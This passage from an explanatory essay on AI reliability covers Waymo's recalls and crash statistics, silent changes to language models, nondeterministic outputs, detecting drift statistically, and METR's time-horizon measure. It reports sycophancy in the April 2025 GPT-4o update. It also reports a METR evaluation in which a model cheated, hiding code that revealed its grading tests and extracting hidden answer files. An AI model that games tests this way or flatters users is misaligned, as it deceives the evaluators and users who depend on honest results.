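Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. One concerned the closed lanes, for which Waymo had no permanent remedy yet. The other followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer.

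The freeway ban is crude and rules out many trips that would have been safe. But it keeps cars out of closed freeway lanes even if their software would fail to recognize the cones. The narrower June correction, which let cars use freeways except where there was construction, depended on the software to recognize the construction.

### Waymo's crash rates

Even so, the available evidence suggests that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. Rivers mentions Waymo's claim that its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than people do. A peer-reviewed comparison by Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. They compared the rate per mile of crashes that Waymo had reported to NHTSA with rates for human drivers in the same cities, which they estimated largely from police records. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer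 crashes with a suspected serious injury, but the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 39 to 99 per cent, because the estimate rests on very few such crashes.

The Los Angeles Times offers some support from outside the company. Its article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) cites the newspaper's analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in the previous year, but the company had also put many more cars on the road.

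The comparison has weaknesses. Waymo's employees chose the human benchmark, and choosing one is difficult because people often don't report minor crashes to the police. The benchmark also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that a Waymo car is as safe as a careful, sober driver. Accounting for these weaknesses would probably affect how large Waymo's advantage is more than whether it has one, at least for injuries.

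More importantly, the figures leave out some risks. Waymo's 2026 filing describes the human benchmarks as being for surface streets, so the comparison does not show how safe the cars are on freeways. The crash rate also excludes violations that don't lead to a crash. Waymo reported no collisions in the school bus recall or in the autumn's closed-lane incidents, so dozens of violations did not affect the rate. A car could drive past a stopped school bus many times before a child stepped out. The crash record is good evidence about average safety on the roads Waymo has driven, but it would look much the same whether or not the company knew its cars' limits.

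### How many miles are enough

Deaths are so rare that even a very large fleet has trouble measuring them. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organization RAND, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel. Americans died in traffic at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. The 3/*n* formula for clean records gives the distance needed to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a driverless fleet's rate is no higher:

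*n* = 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles without a death.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years. Estimating the death rate itself to within 20 per cent would require observing about 96 deaths, because the uncertainty in a count of *k* rare events is roughly 1.96/√*k* of the total. At the death rate for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles.

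Waymo reported 127 million driverless miles by the end of September 2025. At the average American rate, human drivers would have had about 1.4 deaths over that distance, with a 25 per cent chance of none. Even a record of no deaths would therefore have been weak evidence that the cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo cars have in fact been involved in a few fatal crashes, though other drivers appear to have caused them. Serious injuries are much more common than deaths, so the company's researchers can already report a difference in serious injury rates.

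### Counting miles from an older version

Those 127 million miles also cover many versions of the software. The release that caused the school bus problem was in wide use for about two months. Waymo's total had risen by 31 million miles in the previous quarter, so one version might drive about 20 million miles in two months. If nobody died in that time, the 3/*n* formula would show only that the version's death rate was below one per 6.7 million miles, a limit about fourteen times the human rate. At that pace, Waymo would have to keep one version in use for more than two years to reach 275 million miles. A fleet ten times as large could do it in under three months, but any fault would then affect ten times as many cars.

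Ignoring all the earlier miles would waste evidence, since most of a new version usually behaves like the old one. The "power prior" method (Ibrahim and Chen, 2000), which medical researchers use to combine a new trial with older ones, counts the earlier miles in part by giving each unit of old evidence a weight *a* between 0 and 1. If neither record contains a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate becomes roughly 3/(*n*new + *a* × *n*old).

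Suppose a new version has driven 20 million miles and its predecessors 200 million, all without a death. With *a* = 0, which ignores the predecessors' miles, the limit is one death per 6.7 million miles. With *a* = 0.5 it is one per 40 million, and with *a* = 1, which counts those miles in full, it is one per 73 million. Most of the apparent safety therefore comes from the choice of *a*, which is a judgement about how similar the versions are and cannot be calculated from the mileage. After the August 2025 release, a weight near 1 may have been right for braking behind a slowing car, but the weight for waiting at a school bus should have been near 0, and nobody at Waymo knew that at the time.

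*On reliability assessment when a software-based system is replaced by a thought-to-be-better one* (Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2020) divides the judgement into two parts, how reliable the old system was and how confident an assessor can be that the new one is no worse. In a simplified example, if there is a 5 per cent chance that the old version was less safe than required and a 10 per cent chance that the new version is worse than the old, the chance that the new version is less safe than required is at most 15 per cent. This is because the new version can fall short only if at least one of those two things is true.

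This is more honest than a single weight because the company must state its confidence in the update. The paper also warns against using the old software's estimated reliability as the starting point for testing the new software, even if the assessor is certain that the new software is better, because the result can be too optimistic.

The company still has to justify the 10 per cent. It could use its history of updates, but that history is short. By the 3/*n* formula, after thirty releases in a row without a dangerous new fault, there could still be up to a 10 per cent chance of one in the next release, and Waymo's own run of such releases ended in August 2025. Engineers can also replay recorded drives with the old and new versions and look for differences. This would have exposed the school bus problem if the recordings had included enough stopped buses and someone had checked how long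 the car waited. Downer's argument about stable aircraft designs suggests changing less at a time, but Waymo also needs updates to correct the faults it finds.

Miles are also a poor unit for many of these questions. A car may drive thousands of miles without meeting a stopped school bus, so it makes more sense to count encounters with stopped school buses, restarting the count when an update affects how the car handles them. A large fleet could have thousands of these encounters in a school term, but it might wait years for a second citywide power cut.

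## Language models that change while in use

Waymo decides when to update its cars, but a company that builds a product on another company's language model often can't choose when the model changes. The product sends prompts to the supplier's computers through an API (application programming interface) and receives text in return, and the supplier can change the system that produces the text. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how suppliers update a model's weights, its safety policies and the machines that run it while the address for sending prompts stays the same. With ordinary software components, a developer chooses when to adopt a new version and can test it first.

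The company using the model (the operator) may have found a prompt wording that gets answers in the right format, or decided which answers an employee should check. If the supplier changes the model, these methods can suddenly stop working.

### GPT-4 in 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) provided the best-known early evidence of such changes in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. In one test, they asked whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime and told the model to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent. Its average response shrank from 638 characters to about 4, because the June version left out the steps and gave only its final answer. The older GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent over the same period.

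Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had lost ability. Narayanan and Kapoor disagreed in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an article in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. A model acquires its abilities in pre-training, which takes months and costs too much to repeat. Developers then regularly adjust its behaviour by fine-tuning, a much cheaper kind of training that can suppress an ability without removing it.

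Narayanan and Kapoor also found a flaw in the test. The first version of the study used only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100 per cent. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". Neither version did the divisions; the March version listed the possible divisors and then skipped to an answer.

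Chen and colleagues later revised the test to include 500 composites, and the March version still scored 84 per cent. The two tests used different composites, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the reply. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About four-fifths of those are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and the March version could probably recognize many of these easy cases. The two tests gave consistent results for the June version, which classified about 99 per cent of the numbers in the revised test as composite.

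Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the study doesn't show a loss of ability, but they accept that this is little comfort to an operator. If a prompt stops working, the product that depends on it breaks, even if a different prompt would work. The June version of GPT-4 also added explanatory text around the code it wrote. People might find this helpful, but software that tried to run the whole answer as code would fail. Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to tell in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

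### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT, four days after starting to release it. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI published two accounts. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how. During training, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kinds of response that score highly. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes intended to make better use of memory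 and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Most of the tests before release had good results. Offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, found no serious problem. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with other people's, and the group seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company released the new version because it gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' unease.

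The A/B test was a poor way to find this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward signal used. A model that had learned to please people too much would naturally do well on those ratings.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model's behaviour was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

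Afterwards OpenAI wrote a new release rule under which problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality problems, can block a launch. The company committed to acting on testers' impressions or indirect measurements even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early and announce even small changes.

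The rule is sensible but hard to apply. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If they feel that way about most updates, either the rule will block most of them or people will learn to ignore it. The company made only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, so it had few cases to judge from.

### Anthropic's three faults

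A model's answers can also get worse when nobody has changed the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that three faults in the company's computer systems degraded answers from its Claude models in August and early September 2025.

The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's software started sending about 0.8 per cent of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer prompts. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread work among its servers greatly increased that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a long run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

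The second fault, on 25 August, occasionally gave high probabilities to words or characters that did not belong, so Thai characters could appear in an English answer. The third could make the software drop the most probable next word. Anthropic had added a workaround for a similar problem in December 2024. In August its engineers removed it, believing they had fixed the cause, but the workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in another piece of software. The flushing procedure at Lancaster may have given similar accidental protection.

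Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late in the month as complaints became more frequent. Its evaluations had missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because the results were noisy. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

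Specific examples from users helped engineers separate the three faults. For instance, reports about the older model Opus 3 matched the third fault, so Anthropic undid the change for that model as well. On 12 September, Anthropic announced in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes. The announcement came more than five weeks after the first fault began. Anthropic then developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

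### Two cases from 2026

Users were again the ones who noticed when Claude Code got worse in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

| Change | Reason | What went wrong | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, so the model spends less time on a problem | Long waits made the program seem frozen | Users found the tool less intelligent | 4 March to 7 April |
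| Delete old reasoning when a user returns after an hour's break | Make it cheaper and faster to resume | A bug deleted reasoning at every later turn, so the model seemed forgetful | 26 March to 10 April |
| Tell the model to write less | The newest model was wordy | Coding quality fell | 16 to 20 April |

The deletion bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. The instruction to write less had also passed several weeks of testing. Engineers found a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation only when they removed lines of the system prompt one by one and used a broader set of evaluations.

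Anthropic had promised better evaluations after the faults of 2025. Those faults arose in how it served the model, while the new ones arose in a product built on top of it, so the earlier lessons were only partly relevant. The company has now promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model, have more staff use the public version, and introduce risky changes gradually. It says the API was unaffected throughout, so an operator who checked the model through the API would have found nothing wrong.

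In the other case, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted in January 2026 that the company had "screwed up" the writing quality of its model GPT-5.2. Futurism's *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT* quotes him as saying that OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning and coding. A supplier can improve a model for most of its customers while making it worse for an operator who uses it to write advertisements.

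### Why one version gives different answers

Operators have trouble detecting these changes partly because an unchanged model can also answer the same prompt differently. One reason is sampling, the random choice of each next token (a word or piece of a word). The software calculates each token's probability from the scores *z* that the model gives:

*P*(token *i*) = e^(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*zⱼ*/*T*)

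*T* is a setting called the temperature. Suppose there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. The software picks the first token 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, and 88 per cent of the time at 0.5. At a temperature of 0, it always picks the token with the highest score, so an operator might expect the answers to be repeatable.

A language model usually doesn't give the same answer every time it gets the same prompt, even at a temperature of 0, where it is meant to always pick the most likely next token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test in which researchers asked an open model to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of 0. They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 said that Feynman was born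 in "Queens, New York" and the other 8 said "New York City".

The differences come from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

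A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the hardware divides these sums. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different scores when the server is busy. If two tokens have almost equal scores, the difference can change which one the software picks, and that choice affects the rest of the answer.

Thinking Machines Lab wrote software that adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test, an improved version of the software took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building this method into SGLang, a program for running language models. But the method guarantees the same answer only on one type of chip, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation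 of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). That paper also cites a study by Yuan and colleagues in which accuracy on a mathematics exam varied by up to 9 per cent with the batch size and with the type and number of chips. The exam has only thirty problems, so this is a difference of two or three problems, which could be enough to change which of two models scores higher.

Repeatable answers aren't necessarily correct, and a slight rewording of the prompt can still change them. They are mainly useful for diagnosis. If an unchanged system always gives the same answer to the same prompt, a different answer means something in the system has changed.

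### Telling a change from noise

Most operators can't get repeatable answers from a supplier, so they need statistics. Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of an operator's test prompts correctly, and the operator wants to know whether a new version has fallen to 87 per cent. If it tests each version on a separate random set of *n* prompts, it needs about:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.87 × 0.13) / 0.03² ≈ 1,770 prompts per version.

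The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent when accuracy hasn't changed. The 0.84 sets the test's power, the chance of detecting the fall if it is real, at 80 per cent. With only 200 prompts per version, that chance would be about 15 per cent.

An operator can detect a decline with fewer prompts by giving both versions the same ones and counting only those that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If the new version gets 5 per cent of the prompts wrong that the old one got right, and gets 2 per cent right that the old one got wrong, about 600 prompts are enough to detect the decline. This works well if the two versions mostly agree.

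The same arithmetic helps to explain why Anthropic's evaluations missed the misdirected requests. Even if all of the 0.8 per cent had received wrong answers, a model with 90 per cent accuracy would have fallen only to about 89.3 per cent. Detecting a fall that small with separate sets of prompts would take about 28,000 prompts before the fault and another 28,000 after it. People who got a long run of bad answers could notice the fault much more easily.

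Testing more often produces more false alarms. An operator who ran a test at the 5 per cent level every day would get about 18 false alarms a year from a model that never changed. A stricter level would reduce the false alarms, but the operator would need more prompts to keep the same power to detect a real change.

### What operators can do

The simplest protection is to pin a version, which means requesting a dated snapshot of the model instead of the newest version. This keeps the supplier's planned updates out of the operator's product until the operator is ready. It would not have prevented Anthropic's 2025 faults, which arose in the systems that served the model. Pinning also preserves existing faults, as it would have for an operator who had pinned the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

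Customers can't easily verify that a pinned version stays the same. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) propose a cheap test in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the probabilities the model gives to the most likely tokens. They repeat this several times on each of two dates and compare the averages. To check whether a difference could be due to chance, they shuffle the results between the two dates many times and count how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones.

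The test can detect a single step of fine-tuning. Running it every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with $332 for a test of 100 algebra questions. The researchers monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 involved open-weight models, which anyone can download and offer as a service.

The method works only if the supplier reveals the probabilities, as 23 per cent of services on one large marketplace did. It also reacts to harmless changes, such as different hardware, and doesn't show whether a change has affected the operator's own task. An operator could use it to decide when to run a more expensive test.

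The usual check is a regression test, a fixed set of prompts that the operator runs on each new version to see whether what used to work still does. An operator can build the set from its own work, which makes it more relevant than the supplier's general evaluations. But the test covers only the faults somebody thought to look for; OpenAI, for example, had many tests but none for sycophancy.

Operators can also monitor the answers their customers receive. A changed model still returns answers that look normal, so counting error messages is not enough. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) recommends tracking the length of answers and their similarity to earlier ones. It estimates that operators take between a day and several weeks to detect a silent change. Tracking length would have caught the drop in GPT-4's answers from 638 characters to 4, but it would miss a wrong answer of the usual length.

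An operator that changes versions can release the new one in stages, starting with a small share of its customers. This limits the harm, but the operator learns more slowly. If an operator with 10,000 requests a day sends 1 per cent of them to the new version, it needs about 18 days to collect 1,770 answers, and somebody has to check them. A short trial can also miss effects that build up slowly. OpenAI said in its first account of the GPT-4o update that it had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Staged release also requires access to both versions, so it doesn't help with changes the supplier makes without warning.

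Suppliers eventually withdraw old versions. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that OpenAI kept its snapshots for only a few months and required developers to update regularly. An operator that finds the new version worse can rewrite its prompts or find another supplier, but it can't keep using the old version after the supplier withdraws it. Withdrawal also limits how long the operator can use its test results. If a snapshot lasts six months and testing takes two, the operator can use the results for four months before it must test a new version.

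An operator that wants to keep its language model from changing can download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers. It can then keep the same version for as long as it likes, and software such as SGLang can make the answers repeatable. However, it has to pay for the hardware and staff, and may have to accept a less capable model. It still has to watch for changes in what its customers ask, because inputs can change while the weights stay fixed, as happened with Michigan's sepsis model when the pandemic changed the patients.

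## The search for tasks on which language models can be relied on

An operator that keeps its language model fixed still has to decide which jobs to give it. Waymo's cars come with a list of permitted roads and weather, but a general language model has no comparable list because its supplier sells it for almost any work that people can do in text. The operator therefore needs a way to predict which tasks the model is likely to do properly.

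### METR's time horizon

The best-known method sorts tasks by how long they take a person. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which describes a suite of 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. In one of the shortest, the model picks out a particular type of file from four file names, which takes a person about 3 seconds. The longest tasks take up to 30 hours.

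METR timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, in more than 800 attempts that took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. Each model then tried each task about eight times as an agent, able to run programs and take many steps by itself. A program scored the results, and METR converted every score to a pass or a fail.

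METR then fitted a logistic curve to each model's results, the same shape of curve that Epic's first sepsis model used:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon. The 80 per cent horizon is the task length at which *p* is 0.8.

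In 2025 the leading model, OpenAI's o3, had a 50 per cent horizon of about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which made the measure famous. But a model that fails half the time is useless to most operators unless someone checks its work. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a graph of 50 per cent success does not address reliability at all, and that nobody has data for 95 or 99 per cent success.

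### Reading the curve at 99 per cent

The curve makes it possible to calculate what those missing figures would be. On METR's original suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 289 minutes at 50 per cent and 27 minutes at 80 per cent. Since a success rate of 80 per cent means odds of 4 to 1, these two points give the slope:

*β* = ln 4 / ln(289/27) ≈ 0.585

The table shows what the curve implies at higher success rates. The last column uses a simpler curve, discussed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent had the same chance of failing in every minute of work, its chance of success would halve with every additional 289 minutes.

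| Success rate | Task length, METR's logistic curve | Task length, constant chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes | 93 minutes |
| 95% | 2 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds | 4 minutes |

The last two rows extrapolate beyond what the data support. Kwa and colleagues say that their task suite is too small to measure horizons at 95 per cent with confidence. At 99.9 per cent the logistic curve gives about an eighth of a second, which is too short for a person to do anything. The estimates also depend heavily on the choice of curve. At 99 per cent the two curves differ by a factor of more than thirty, although the constant-failure curve fits this model worse, predicting 93 minutes at 80 per cent where METR found 27. An operator therefore can't use a horizon of nearly five hours to work out which tasks the model will almost never fail.

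*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives a more specific reason to doubt the figure of 2 minutes. It reanalyses results from 26 models on METR's enlarged suite of 228 tasks, letting the relationship between length and difficulty curve to fit the data. Longer tasks were generally harder, but between 2 and 30 minutes a task's length barely predicted its difficulty. The calculation for Claude Opus 4.5 goes from 27 minutes down to 2, which is almost exactly this range. An operator that restricted a model to five-minute tasks instead of half-hour ones might therefore gain very little reliability.

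Nguyen and Fithian also looked at repeated attempts by the same model at the same task. If each attempt were independent, with a probability of success that depended only on the model and the task's length, about 60 per cent of these sets of attempts would be all passes or all failures. The actual figure was 83 per cent. A success rate of 50 per cent at a given length therefore largely reflects a mixture of tasks that the model nearly always passes and tasks that it nearly always fails. This is encouraging, because an operator can discover a repeatable failure by trying the task, although length is not a good guide to which tasks the model will fail.

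The length of a task also depends on who is doing it. When METR tested models on changes to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the models' performance matched the contractors' times. A task that takes a contractor 27 minutes could take an operator's own expert between 1.5 and 5 minutes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, calculates that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower every time horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. METR's measure is therefore a better guide to how fast models improve than to what a particular model can do.

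The tasks are also less messy than most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* stresses differences that METR itself had listed: a program can score every task, no other agents are involved, and mistakes carry a penalty in very few tasks. The lack of penalties matters most for safety, because an agent that gives up and one that deletes the customer's files are both scored as one failure. Kwa and colleagues found that models performed worse on messier tasks of the same length, although they were improving on those about as quickly as on the less messy ones.

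### A suite that ran out of hard tasks

METR measures a model's horizon, the task length at which the model fails half the time, so it needs tasks that the model fails. By early 2026 it was running short of them. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement was very noisy. METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable because its suite has few tasks that long.

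A different difficulty appeared in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to mark the final answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

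| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

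Counting cheating as failure is right for operators, who want software that works and not just software that passes the tests. But operators often rely on tests to check a model's work. An operator who relied on them here could have recorded many of the cheating attempts as successes and concluded that the model was reliable on long tasks.

METR has since added harder tasks. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, the new tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations,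 its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Longer tasks would make it possible to measure longer horizons, but timing people on them takes a lot of work. Suppose METR wanted 100 tasks that each take a person a month, or 167 working hours, and had four people attempt each one. That would take 66,800 hours, or about 33 years of full-time work. Unless METR hired a great many people at once, the models would be long out of date by the time it finished. METR could estimate the times instead, but the horizon would then be harder to interpret because it would no longer be based on how long real people took. Nguyen and Fithian add that difficulty may not keep rising with length in the same way beyond the present range.

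### Mistakes on easy questions

An operator could also sort tasks by how hard people find them. We expect someone who can do long division to be able to add, and this sorting would be useful if the same were true of models. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested this in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), using 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The questions covered addition, anagrams, the locations of cities, science, and transformations of text such as rearranging a schedule.

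The researchers gave each question a difficulty score from 0 to 100, meant to represent the percentage of people expected to fail it. For addition, they based the score on how many times a person has to carry a digit. They asked the models every question in 15 wordings and sorted the responses into correct answers, wrong answers and failures to answer.

Models did worse on questions that people found harder, so human difficulty has some value as a guide, but even the easiest questions were not safe. No LLaMA model answered even 60 per cent of the questions correctly at the lowest difficulty level in any of the five areas, after the science scores were corrected for guessing. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions. Only science came close to having a safe range, with GPT-4 almost perfect up to medium difficulty. Newer models also left far fewer questions unanswered,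 but many of the additional answers were wrong.

A model could add two 50-digit numbers correctly and then fail on 3,913 plus 92. A person who had watched it add the longer numbers would reasonably trust it with the shorter ones. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues suggest that developers had added difficult examples to the training data and rewarded models for always attempting an answer, without making sure the models got easy cases right.

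Those results are now dated, and the study left out models that reason at length before answering or use tools such as a calculator. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of similar mistakes by newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but selected examples don't show how often such mistakes occur.

Tests from 2026 find much higher accuracy on well-defined questions. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports scores close to 100 per cent, with no detectable difference between published questions and new ones. The errors were mostly on questions that required probability calculations or concerned science that was still changing. These results cover only a small part of what an operator wants to know about a model's reliability, but a genetics teacher could use such a model for most of a course and check its probability answers by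 hand.

The five models also tended to give the same wrong answers to the hardest questions. If an operator used a second company's model to check the first, both could fail together, as both engines of an aircraft can when it flies through a flock of birds. The second model would therefore help least on the questions where checking is most needed.

Another study from 2026, *Beyond accuracy*, tested twelve models as tools for automating educational assessment and ran each one three times. Several made no errors on the runs they completed but failed completely on at least one other. A conventional single-run test could have ranked these models among the best. Easy tasks are safer than they were in 2023, but a high score on one run doesn't establish that any of these tasks is safe to leave unchecked.

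### Predicting success from a task's demands

Several of the researchers who found errors on easy questions have since developed a more promising way to predict them. In Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, a single measure of difficulty gives way to 18 scales. These cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's beliefs, knowledge of particular fields, and features such as how unusual a question is. (Nature published the final version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in April 2026.)

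Each scale has written criteria for levels from 0 to 5 and above. A language model applied them to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The researchers ran 15 models on the questions and estimated each model's ability on each scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question requires 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is 2, well below the 4 that the question requires.

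For finer predictions, the researchers trained a separate program on each model's record. Each program combines many decision trees to estimate the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, based on the question's 18 demand levels and how hard its answer is to guess.

The table gives averages across the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. The AUC measures how well the program ranks questions the model gets right above those it gets wrong. The calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability of success and how often the model succeeded.

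| Where the new questions come from | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the program was trained on | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Tasks left out of its training | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of its training | 0.75 | 0.04 |

These results are useful, since a model's average benchmark score gives every question the same chance of success and so has an AUC of 0.5. The program also kept more of its accuracy on new benchmarks than two alternatives that worked from the question's text.

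Suppose an operator uses such predictions with a model that fails on 16 per cent of questions, as OpenAI's o1 did in this study. The operator gives the model only the half with the highest predicted chances of success and sends the rest to people. If the predictions follow two equally wide bell curves, one for successes and one for failures, an AUC of 0.84 would reduce the failure rate on the questions the model receives to about 4 per cent, and an AUC of 0.75 would reduce it to about 7 per cent. That is a large improvement for work that someone will check later, but still too many failures for work that nobody checks.

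The bottom row of the table is the most relevant to a new use, and it has the worst results. The drop was largest for models that reason before answering, which are the kind most operators now use. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues attribute much of the drop to their set of questions, which lacked some combinations of demands and had too few very hard questions. More questions would probably help, but Downer's problem of relevance would remain. The researchers would still have to decide which demands to include, and a task could be difficult for a reason that none of the 18 scales measures.

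The method is well suited to models that change often. After a developer releases a new version, someone can run it on the same questions and train a new prediction program. Training took the researchers about 4 seconds per model on a laptop processor. Running the model on the questions takes longer, but nobody has to wait for years of use. The newest models in the study, such as o1 and several based on DeepSeek-R1, are now old, and few of the study's tasks involve taking actions, so it is unclear how well the scales work for current agents.

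### Running the same task again

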